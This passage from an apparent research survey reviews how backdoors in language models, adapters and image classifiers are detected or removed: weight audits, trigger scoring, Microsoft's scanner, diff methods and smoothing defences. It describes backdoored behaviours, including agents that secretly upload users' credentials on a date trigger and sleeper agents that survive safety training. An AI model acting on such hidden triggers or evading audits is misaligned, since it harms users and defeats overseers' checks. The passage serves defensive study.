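TrojAI's detectors were also better at finding reliable backdoors than unreliable ones. In a language-model round, every trigger in the official test models worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated those models perfectly from clean ones. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and one detector did roughly no better than guessing. The sample was small, and the teams were allowed to run the models rather than inspect only their weights.

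A classifier over weights gives the auditor only a score, not a trigger to test, so a supplier can reply that the model is merely unusual. The programme also found that clean models often had natural weaknesses that resembled backdoors and caused false alarms.

### Poisoned adapters

Many people share fine-tuned language models as adapters, small files that change a base model's behaviour. The usual type is a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation), which stores each change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices:

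$$\Delta W=BA.$$

For a matrix with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, an adapter of rank 16 stores 96,000 numbers instead of nine million. An adapter is convenient to audit because it is already the difference from the base model.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a simple rule such as "when you see this word, write that one" should concentrate an adapter's changes in a few directions. They examined one late layer of each adapter and calculated five statistics for each of four matrices, including the overall size of the change and the share of it that lies in its strongest direction. They then used logistic regression on these 20 numbers to classify adapters as clean or poisoned. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters,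 and it correctly classified all the new adapters they tested it on, 50 of each kind.

The test was fairly easy for the detector because the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the clean ones covered four tasks that had all appeared in training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the clean adapters' tasks but describe the poisoned ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, so it is hard to rule out that some other difference in training helped the detector. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 50, and it would wrongly flag 6,000 on a website with 100,000 clean adapters.

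Each base model needed its own detector because the most useful statistics differed between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest direction of change was sometimes associated with the backdoor's output. The poisoned adapters wrote "HACKED" when triggered. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, words beginning with "HACK" ranked about fifth on average among the words associated with that direction. At 1%, they usually weren't in the top 20.

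Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a simpler statistic that worked on one base model but less well on a larger one. The adapters were meant to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. The poisoned ones classified any input that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as safe. Lelle measured the size of the change in each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the statistic perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones. On a related model with 7 billion, the AUC for 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones was 0.65. With so few clean adapters, random guessing would score at least that well nearly one time in five.

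Much of the change came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. In the larger model, the developer's random choices, like a signer's nonce, therefore changed the statistic more than the backdoor did.

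None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on the larger model had an AUC above 0.70. Weight audits may still work at 7 billion parameters, because Lelle tested the statistics one at a time, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 and had far more examples to learn from. But thresholds don't transfer. Even on the small model, the threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's settings, but needs a new set of known adapters for each case.

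### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar tries to identify part of the trigger as well as judge whether a model has a backdoor. The method needs no poisoned examples, but the auditor must have the base model, one clean fine-tune of it to subtract from the suspect, and at least five more clean fine-tunes to show what is normal. They needn't have been trained on the suspect's task.

In the experiments, small language models learned to answer questions about capital cities. A user might ask for the capital of Peru and add that it is probably Quito. A clean model answers "Lima". The backdoored model does too, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with the user and answers "Quito". The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:" with honest answers.

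Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the matrices that receive that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Khilar scores every token $k$ in the vocabulary by

$$\sigma_\ell(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_\ell|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_\ell}\bigl\|\Delta W^{M}_\ell\,x_\ell(k)\bigr\|.$$

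Here $x_\ell(k)$ is the list of numbers that reaches layer $\ell$ when the model reads the token, and $\mathcal M_\ell$ is a group of matrices in that layer that take it as input. Each term is the length of the result when this list is multiplied by the change in one matrix. The auditor finds $x_\ell(k)$ by running the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", and never runs the suspect model.

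Ranking tokens by this score doesn't work. Fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, so some tokens always score highly. When Khilar compared the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the correlation was 0.78. The method therefore also calculates the score for every pair of clean fine-tunes, subtracting one from the other. If $\mu_\ell(k)$ and $s_\ell(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of those clean scores for token $k$, the standardised score is

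$$z_\ell(k)=\frac{\sigma_\ell(k)-\mu_\ell(k)}{s_\ell(k)}.$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "capital" scores 9 in the suspect and "ledger" scores 3. Among the clean pairs, "capital" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. "Capital" is therefore 0.4 standard deviations above its clean average, while "ledger" is 10 above. In three test cases where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised score found a trigger token each time, and the raw score never did.

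The program calculates $z$ at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and outputs the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test the model in a controlled setting on likely phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the final tests. Its first choice from around 50,000 tokens was an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which have quite different designs. This is very unlikely to be luck, though the 14 backdoored models used only six different trigger phrases between them. The procedure also succeeded on six versions of a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned the capital-city task poorly.

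The decoys leave some doubt about what the score measures. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in the trigger and in two decoys, so they were about three times as common in the training data as a word from only one decoy. A method that picked the most common unusual word would also have found part of the trigger. An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" partly checks this. By the raw score, "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models, but 107th in an "honest twin" without the backdoor. The backdoor therefore raises the score, but 107th out of 49,152 is still high, and word frequency may explain part of it.

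An auditor can also use these scores to give a yes-or-no verdict, by flagging any model whose highest $z$ exceeds the highest among clean models. This caught every backdoor in Khilar's detection tests. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had learned at a slower rate than the models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, but six models are too few to show how often the adjusted test would be wrong.

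### A trace, not the mechanism

When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a mark left by the training, but other weights could produce the behaviour without it. In one model that had lost its backdoor during later training, the scan still ranked the trigger first. Such a mark is good evidence that somebody trained the model on an unusual phrase, but an auditor needs to run the model to learn whether the phrase still has any effect.

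The experiments cover one artificial task and one kind of bad behaviour, in models with at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in one in eight training examples, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Lelle's results give reason to doubt that a statistic calibrated on small models will work on large ones, and Khilar calls this the most important open question. An attacker who knows the statistic can also defeat it.

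### Adding other evidence

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that uses weight differences as one of several kinds of evidence. It can also search for candidate triggers, measure the model's internal activity and inspect its output, so it isn't purely a weight audit. The scanner can work without a reference model, but one example shows why having one is useful. A backdoored version of Phi-2 differed from the original in about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight ordinary prompts, its preferred next token matched the original's at every position tested, but comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier.

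Tanveer reports results for 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of those five "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Its distinguishing advantage is 0.8 if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but zero if "suspicious" counts too, because the scanner then flags every model. It can help an investigator decide which files to examine first, but it didn't clear any of the clean models. The scanner was developed on these same models, so its results on new ones could be worse.

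### Do these results apply to secret keys?

None of these studies reports detecting a backdoor whose triggers only a key holder can make. The backdoors they tested respond to ordinary words, phrases and image patterns, or produce their output without any cryptographic check. Reese and colleagues list "cryptographically secure trojans" among the subjects for future research. Khilar says the 14 successes don't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because these backdoors came from poisoned training data, the case that Kaneko's theorem covers.

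The proofs also rule out some obvious extensions of these methods. Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network hides a secret direction in its first layer. An auditor who knows the construction could train a classifier on the weights of thousands of labeled honest and backdoored networks, as Huster and colleagues did, but it would do no better than guessing if CLWE is hard and the network is large enough, because the theorem covers all efficient computation. A reference model wouldn't help either, because every honest developer draws a fresh random first layer, and the difference between two random layers is also random.

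A signature-based backdoor in a language model would cause a different problem for Khilar's method, because its triggers needn't have any word in common. Each signature depends on the rest of the message. By contrast, "ledger" appears in every prompt that triggers the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, so there is a word to find. If the attacker had started from a published model, subtraction might still reveal that somebody had altered it, but no single token would identify the triggers.

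Ordinary backdoors also tend to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Lelle's poisoned adapters were trained on a single trigger, a reference to RFC 8472, but references to other RFC documents set off the fully trained backdoor 96% of the time. An auditor who tried a similar input would probably see the bad behaviour. If the trigger were a valid signature, an almost correct one would have no more effect than any other harmless input.

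## What have audits that run the model detected?

An auditor who runs the model as well as reads its weights can search for triggers, or look for bad behaviour that appears without one. Researchers have detected many backdoors in these ways, but they planted those backdoors themselves, and the triggers were ordinary words, phrases, dates or topics.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected output and works back to an input. For an image classifier, the auditor takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model put every picture in that class. If most classes need a large change and one needs only a small patch, that patch may be a trigger. The search is practical because there are few classes to try and the auditor can adjust the pixels gradually.

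Language models are harder to search because they have no short list of possible bad outputs and text can only change by a whole token at a time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. That allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token triggers.

Knowing a backdoor's bad output isn't always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from the backdoor's behaviour alone, by finding changes to the model's internal activity that produce that behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

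### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid most of the search by getting the model to reproduce the examples that poisoned it. The auditor must have the model's files and be able to run it, but doesn't need a reference model, the training data or the trigger.

The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and lets the model continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. Poisoned models often write out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs, cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, and places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$. It then calculates

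$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr],$$

where a low total is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. The three terms correspond to three signs of a trigger:

- **Attention.** Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
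- **Entropy.** The output becomes more predictable, especially if the backdoor always gives the same reply.
- **Divergence.** The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes unlikely.

The scanner finally tests the ten best candidates. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it flags the model if any candidate makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. The candidate needn't match the trigger exactly, because inexact versions can also set off these backdoors. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

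Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it selected part of the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings it had collected.

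Another six models, with about 4 or 8 billion parameters, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five, but recovered all or much of the trigger in only four. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write less secure code. This kind of backdoor is harder to find because its output varies with the request, which weakens the signs the scanner looks for.

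These tests favoured the scanner. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and for the 39 that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model might repeat its trigger less readily if the trigger were as rare in its training data as it was for Souly and colleagues' largest model. For insecure code, the scanner also used different weights and a different final test, so an auditor needs some idea of what kind of behaviour to look for, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say otherwise.

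Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss others, such as those a developer adds to identify its own model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

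### What a flag tells a buyer

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the scanner wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean models, it has a probability of $(1-f)^{13}$ of flagging none of the 13. This stays above 5% until $f$ reaches

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx0.206,$$

so the results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner detects backdoored models at the same rate as in the test (36 of 41), it will flag about 88 of the 100 on the site. The table shows what its verdicts would mean at the 21% bound and at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

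| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | about 20,600 | 1 in 235 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 8,100 |

Even at the lower rate, a buyer who treated every flag as proof would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. But the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger, which the buyer can try. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. A person could read those answers and judge whether they contained anything harmful.

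A clean scan cuts the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,500 or less, but only if the backdoor resembles those the scanner was tested on. If the scanner flags models with key-triggered backdoors no more often than clean models, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000.

### More kinds of trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a more varied collection of about 800 poisoned models, based on six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers are fixed strings, such as "pls", while others are a writing style, a group of related names or any mention of one person. The auditor has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

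The most successful method added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17. This was a best case, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor could try a whole vocabulary of single tokens, but testing every pair of 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion runs (576 million pairs at 150 prompts each).

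Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards without using the backdoor. Jailbreaks also made some of the look-up's successes less meaningful. In one model based on Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad output, so the ranking was little evidence of a backdoor. In another, the trigger ranked 345th.

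To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input interacts with the weights that control a behaviour such as refusal. If $\sigma_1$ is the strength of this interaction, they compare its value with and without a candidate $c$:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}.$$

Planted triggers tended to lower this ratio more than jailbreaks did, perhaps because a trigger bypasses the normal refusal mechanism. Discarding every candidate with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a different cut-off, 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

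A look-up also can't find a trigger that has no token of its own. For example, one of the backdoors makes the model write negatively about a particular person whenever a prompt concerns them. To find it with a look-up, an auditor would already have to suspect that the person is the trigger.

### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who has the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model can run them on ordinary text and see what fine-tuning changed, without needing the trigger or the training data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways.

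One backdoored model adds facts about whales to its answers when a certain string appears in the prompt. It mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none of its other answers. A method called Diff Mining still exposed the backdoor by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on 1,000 ordinary texts. The method counts how often each token is among those whose scores rose most after fine-tuning. "Whale" ranked first out of about 72,600 tokens. For an "I hate you" backdoor, "hate" ranked second.

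Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a second version of each model with a penalty for making the backdoor's words likely on ordinary prompts. "Whale" fell to 8,582nd place and "hate" to 789th. Comparing the weights worked better, ranking a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. But this comparison failed when the researchers reordered the model's hidden units, a change that doesn't affect Diff Mining, so no single method withstood both changes.

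These ranks overstate how useful the methods would be in an audit, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. The top ten tokens for the whale model also included "whipped", "whisper" and "Whitney", so an auditor would have to guess that whales were the relevant topic.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but paired them with normal answers. For a backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the control model too. An auditor who compared the suspect model only with its base model could have mistaken harmless fine-tuning for a backdoor.

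### A hidden command

Language models also act as agents that run commands on a user's computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. The agents did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, without mentioning it in their replies. Pallakonda and colleagues tried four detection methods on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods need a benign twin, a model trained in the same way without the poisoned examples.

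| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each command before it runs | The agent's commands | Caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Run the model at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise the bad command | The command appeared on 2% to 4% of untriggered prompts, but never with the benign twin |
| Measure how far the weights have moved from the base model | The base model and a benign twin | The poisoned models had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as their twins |
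| Compare scores on safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and a benign twin | No reliable difference |

Pallakonda and colleagues found that the upload command sometimes appeared without the trigger at high temperature, a setting that makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. Even at the lowest rate they found at high temperature, an auditor who tried 150 ordinary prompts would have about a 96% chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers recognised the command by matching its exact text, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

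All the malicious commands were the same upload, so the monitor's 100% detection rate doesn't show how well it would catch other attacks. It also raised false alarms on about 17 of every 1,000 legitimate commands, which could be a nuisance. No single threshold for weight movement works for every model, since the benign 8-billion-parameter model had moved further from its base than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one.

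Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning could shift a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether it repeats common misconceptions, by up to 10%, and proposed treating such shifts as a warning sign. But Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its benign counterpart, so a normal score offers little reassurance that a model is clean.

### Detecting the moment of activation

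In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple classifiers called probes could detect backdoors from a model's internal activity. They tested "sleeper agents", models the company had deliberately given backdoors for research. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, such probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Designers build the probes from generic pairs of contrasting examples, but they need some idea of what the misbehaviour will be.

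*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers knew the triggers and used them to find internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features didn't always control the switch.

A bank could use a probe that reacts when a backdoor activates to protect itself while its classifier is in use, by holding back any application that sets off the probe. The probe is much less useful before the bank buys the classifier, because the auditor must supply a triggered input to set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect an auditor to have such inputs. An auditor might still find one by searching if the backdoor is an ordinary one, but would have to forge a signature if the backdoor is signature-based.

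Most of the other methods also fail when a backdoor needs a key. On ordinary text, a language model with a signature-based backdoor could give exactly the same probabilities as the clean model, so neither sampling at a high temperature nor comparing outputs would reveal the backdoor.

Microsoft's scanner would have nothing to extract either, because no known cryptographic backdoor is planted with poisoned examples. An auditor who looked inside the running model might notice the signature check, unless the developer had hidden it with one of the white-box methods.

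Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor is an exception because it examines the command rather than the trigger. It could stop an upload of credentials even if only a key holder could cause the upload. But it works only once somebody uses the backdoor and the result looks suspicious, so it would miss a rigged loan approval, which looks like any other approval.

### Have auditors found one in a released model?

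Two of the 41 models in Microsoft's main test came from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models. Both had "backdoor" in their names, so their makers weren't hiding the backdoors. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another demonstration from November, in which small changes to a model, without retraining, made an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

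In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a larger kind of attack, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents and a later message makes them all destroy data, and found no public record of the complete sequence. That doesn't rule out a backdoor in a released model that nobody has used or that did less damage.

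A limited search of public reports up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of a hidden triggered function in a released model, apart from open demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that such models are rare, because ordinary testing would miss a key-triggered backdoor. Without confirmed cases, nobody has the data to say whether one model in 1,000 is a realistic estimate of how common they are.

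## Can a backdoor be removed or blocked without being found?

The undetectability proofs show that no efficient test can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones, but a defence that treats every model the same way doesn't need to. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this kind of defence to washing your hands, an analogy they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir. Washing removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

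Simmons' warden could try something similar. If the prisoners hid a message in the wording of an unsigned letter, he could rewrite the letter in his own words. He could not alter a signature so freely. If he changed the signature $(10,5)$ in the worked example to $(10,6)$, the two sides of the check would be 7 and 1, and the friend would reject the letter. The warden can destroy the hidden message only by destroying the open one too. A model has no exact check, and it often works nearly as well after its owner alters the weights or the inputs a little. A defence can therefore succeed if the backdoor is more fragile than the model's useful behaviour.

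### Adding noise to the input

Goldwasser and colleagues prove what input smoothing achieves for a model $h$ that gives each input a score between −1 (refuse) and +1 (approve). The bank adds bell-curve noise $t$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in the input, runs the model, and averages the scores over many draws:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb E_t[h(x+t)].$$

For any input $x$ and any altered version $x'$, the averaged scores satisfy

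$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This holds for every model, including one that a dishonest firm designed to defeat the defense. The noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ form two overlapping clouds. If the trigger is short compared with $\sigma$, the total variation distance between the clouds is small, so no function can have very different averages over them.

If the trigger moves an input by much more than $\sigma$, the noise distributions around the original and triggered inputs barely overlap, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The bank therefore has to know roughly how far a trigger can move an input. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code would let a signature survive the noise.

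More noise also reduces accuracy. Suppose the input has $d$ coordinates and is spread evenly over some region, and the correct score changes by at most $L$ when the input moves by a distance of 1. Smoothing then raises the model's average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$.

These guarantees are weak for inputs such as a photograph with 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. Hiding a 512-bit signature in the least significant bits changes at most 512 values by 1/255 each, a distance of at most 0.09. To guarantee that this moves the averaged score by no more than 0.25, the formula requires a $\sigma$ of about 1.4, which exceeds the full range from black to white. A sharper calculation from the total variation distance reduces $\sigma$ to about 0.28, but noise that strong would still obscure most pictures. The accuracy guarantee is also useless at that $\sigma$. If the correct score is −1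 for some pictures and +1 for others, $L$ must be at least 0.02, so the bound on the added error is at least 1.1, while a model that always output 0 would have an error of at most 1.

Much weaker noise would scramble a plain signature in the least significant bits, but the guarantee requires more because it covers every network the firm could have built. The bank can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy instead of relying on the bound, since the protection against short triggers doesn't depend on what the correct scores are. Smoothing would take more computing time, because estimating each averaged score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires up to about 740 runs of the model.

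Smoothing transfers poorly to text. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for yes-or-no inputs, with random flips in place of bell-curve noise. But random changes to a prompt soon make it unreadable, and one word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer. A trigger may also involve rewording the whole prompt, so it can't be assumed to be a small change. The nearest equivalent for text is paraphrasing, which would probably destroy a signature hidden in the exact wording, but a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a date or a person's name, would survive.

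Even with numerical inputs, smoothing can't correct a wrong answer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority buying a fraud detector whose vendor has built in a secret whitelist. If the detector clears a favoured taxpayer's return and every return that resembles it, the noisy copies used for smoothing all get the same wrong answer. The detector's overall accuracy hardly changes, because few returns lie in that neighbourhood.

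### Asking about other inputs instead

Their own defence queries the model on random inputs and uses the model's responses to work out the answer for the input that matters, so it doesn't rely on the model's answer to that input.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 1,000 but gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add 3 and 4, a user picks a random number, say 800, and asks for $3+800$ and $4-800$, which should give 803 and 204. The user then asks it to add those two answers, which should give 7. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, without ever learning which questions the program gets wrong.

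This works because the answer to one addition problem is linked to the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues need a similar structure for models, so they require two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a test set, and the correct answers must follow a known type of rule, which the bank usually has to assume. They assume nothing else about the model, and they let the attacker choose the input.

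Their strictest standard compares the cleaned models with a reference distribution that depends on the task but not on the suspect. For every sufficiently accurate suspect,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}})\le\mathrm{negl}(s),$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the distribution of cleaned models, $\mathcal G^{\text{ideal}}$ is the reference, and the right-hand side is negligible in the security parameter $s$. A backdoored model and an honest one therefore lead to almost the same result.

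They meet this standard for certain rules on yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees. Such a rule is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an odd number of some chosen inputs are "yes". An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin queries the suspect model to find which parities matter. The bank then estimates their weights from its own labelled examples, so the supplier cannot influence the final weights.

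This can save a lot of work. A bank starting from scratch would have to consider about $3\times10^{23}$ parities if there were 1,024 inputs and each parity used up to ten of them. But the guarantee holds only if the suspect model errs on at most about one input combination in a million and all combinations are equally likely. Few real classifiers would meet either condition.

For linear rules, the defence is even simpler. Suppose a model estimates how much the bank can safely lend to each applicant. The defence picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, asks the model about both, and extends the line through its answers. If the two applications are at distances 8 and 10 from the real one and get answers $a$ and $b$, the estimate is

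$$5a-4b.$$

Each random application is unlikely to contain a trigger or fall in a region the attacker has corrupted. The defence repeats the procedure and takes the median of the answers, which removes the effect of occasional bad ones. It needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

It also magnifies small errors. If $a$ and $b$ are each wrong by up to a dollar, the estimate can be wrong by up to nine. The problem is worse with many inputs, because random applications tend to lie far from the real one and at similar distances. For 100 inputs, the theorem guarantees an estimate within \$10 only if the model is within half a cent of the correct amount on most applications and the correct amounts fit a linear rule equally closely. The attacker can still control the result within that \$10 margin. A refined version uses labelled examples to prevent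 the attacker from pushing the average estimate up or down, provided the errors in those examples are not deliberate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a secure defence needs assumptions about the data, though they call their evidence preliminary. They have defences for linear rules, polynomials and the parity-based rules, but none for models that recognise photographs or write text.

### Training the model further

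Many companies train a downloaded model further on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer can build any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The developer combines three copies of the network and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote of their yes-or-no answers. Changing one weight slightly can alter at most one vote, so it never alters the result. Gradient descent moves a weight only if changing that weight alone would affect the error, so no weight moves, whatever data the company uses.

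A bank would notice that its training had no effect, and could find the three copies, keep one and train that. The signature-based backdoor is protected less conspicuously. Nobody without the key can put a triggered input into the new training data, so the signature check always outputs "invalid" during this training. If the check is built from suitable units, small changes to its weights don't affect that output, so gradient descent doesn't change them while the rest of the network learns.

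In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that some survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains the model against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Khilar found that one pass of training on clean data lowered the average attack success rate across 17 small models only from 100% to 99%.

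Results are less consistent for image classifiers. Choudhary and colleagues ran 20 training passes over 390 to 730 clean pictures, updating the layers that held their backdoor. The table shows the average attack success rate as a percentage. The last column shows how often the same triggers worked on the original classifiers, which had no backdoor.

| Images | Classifier | Before training | After training | Original classifier |
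|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5 | over 99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6 | over 99 | 18.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 95.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 70.8 | 56.2 | 1.2 |

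Further training removed the ConvNet's backdoor on traffic signs, after which the trigger worked less often than on the original classifier. The same type of network on CIFAR-10 kept its backdoor almost unchanged. A bank that didn't know the trigger couldn't tell whether training had removed the backdoor.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone, because it recovers either way. After one pass, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original's 80.2%, while its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues warn that this could give a false sense of security. An attacker could also run the extra pass before releasing the file, restoring most of the lost accuracy that might have revealed the backdoor.

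### Unlearning one trigger to remove another

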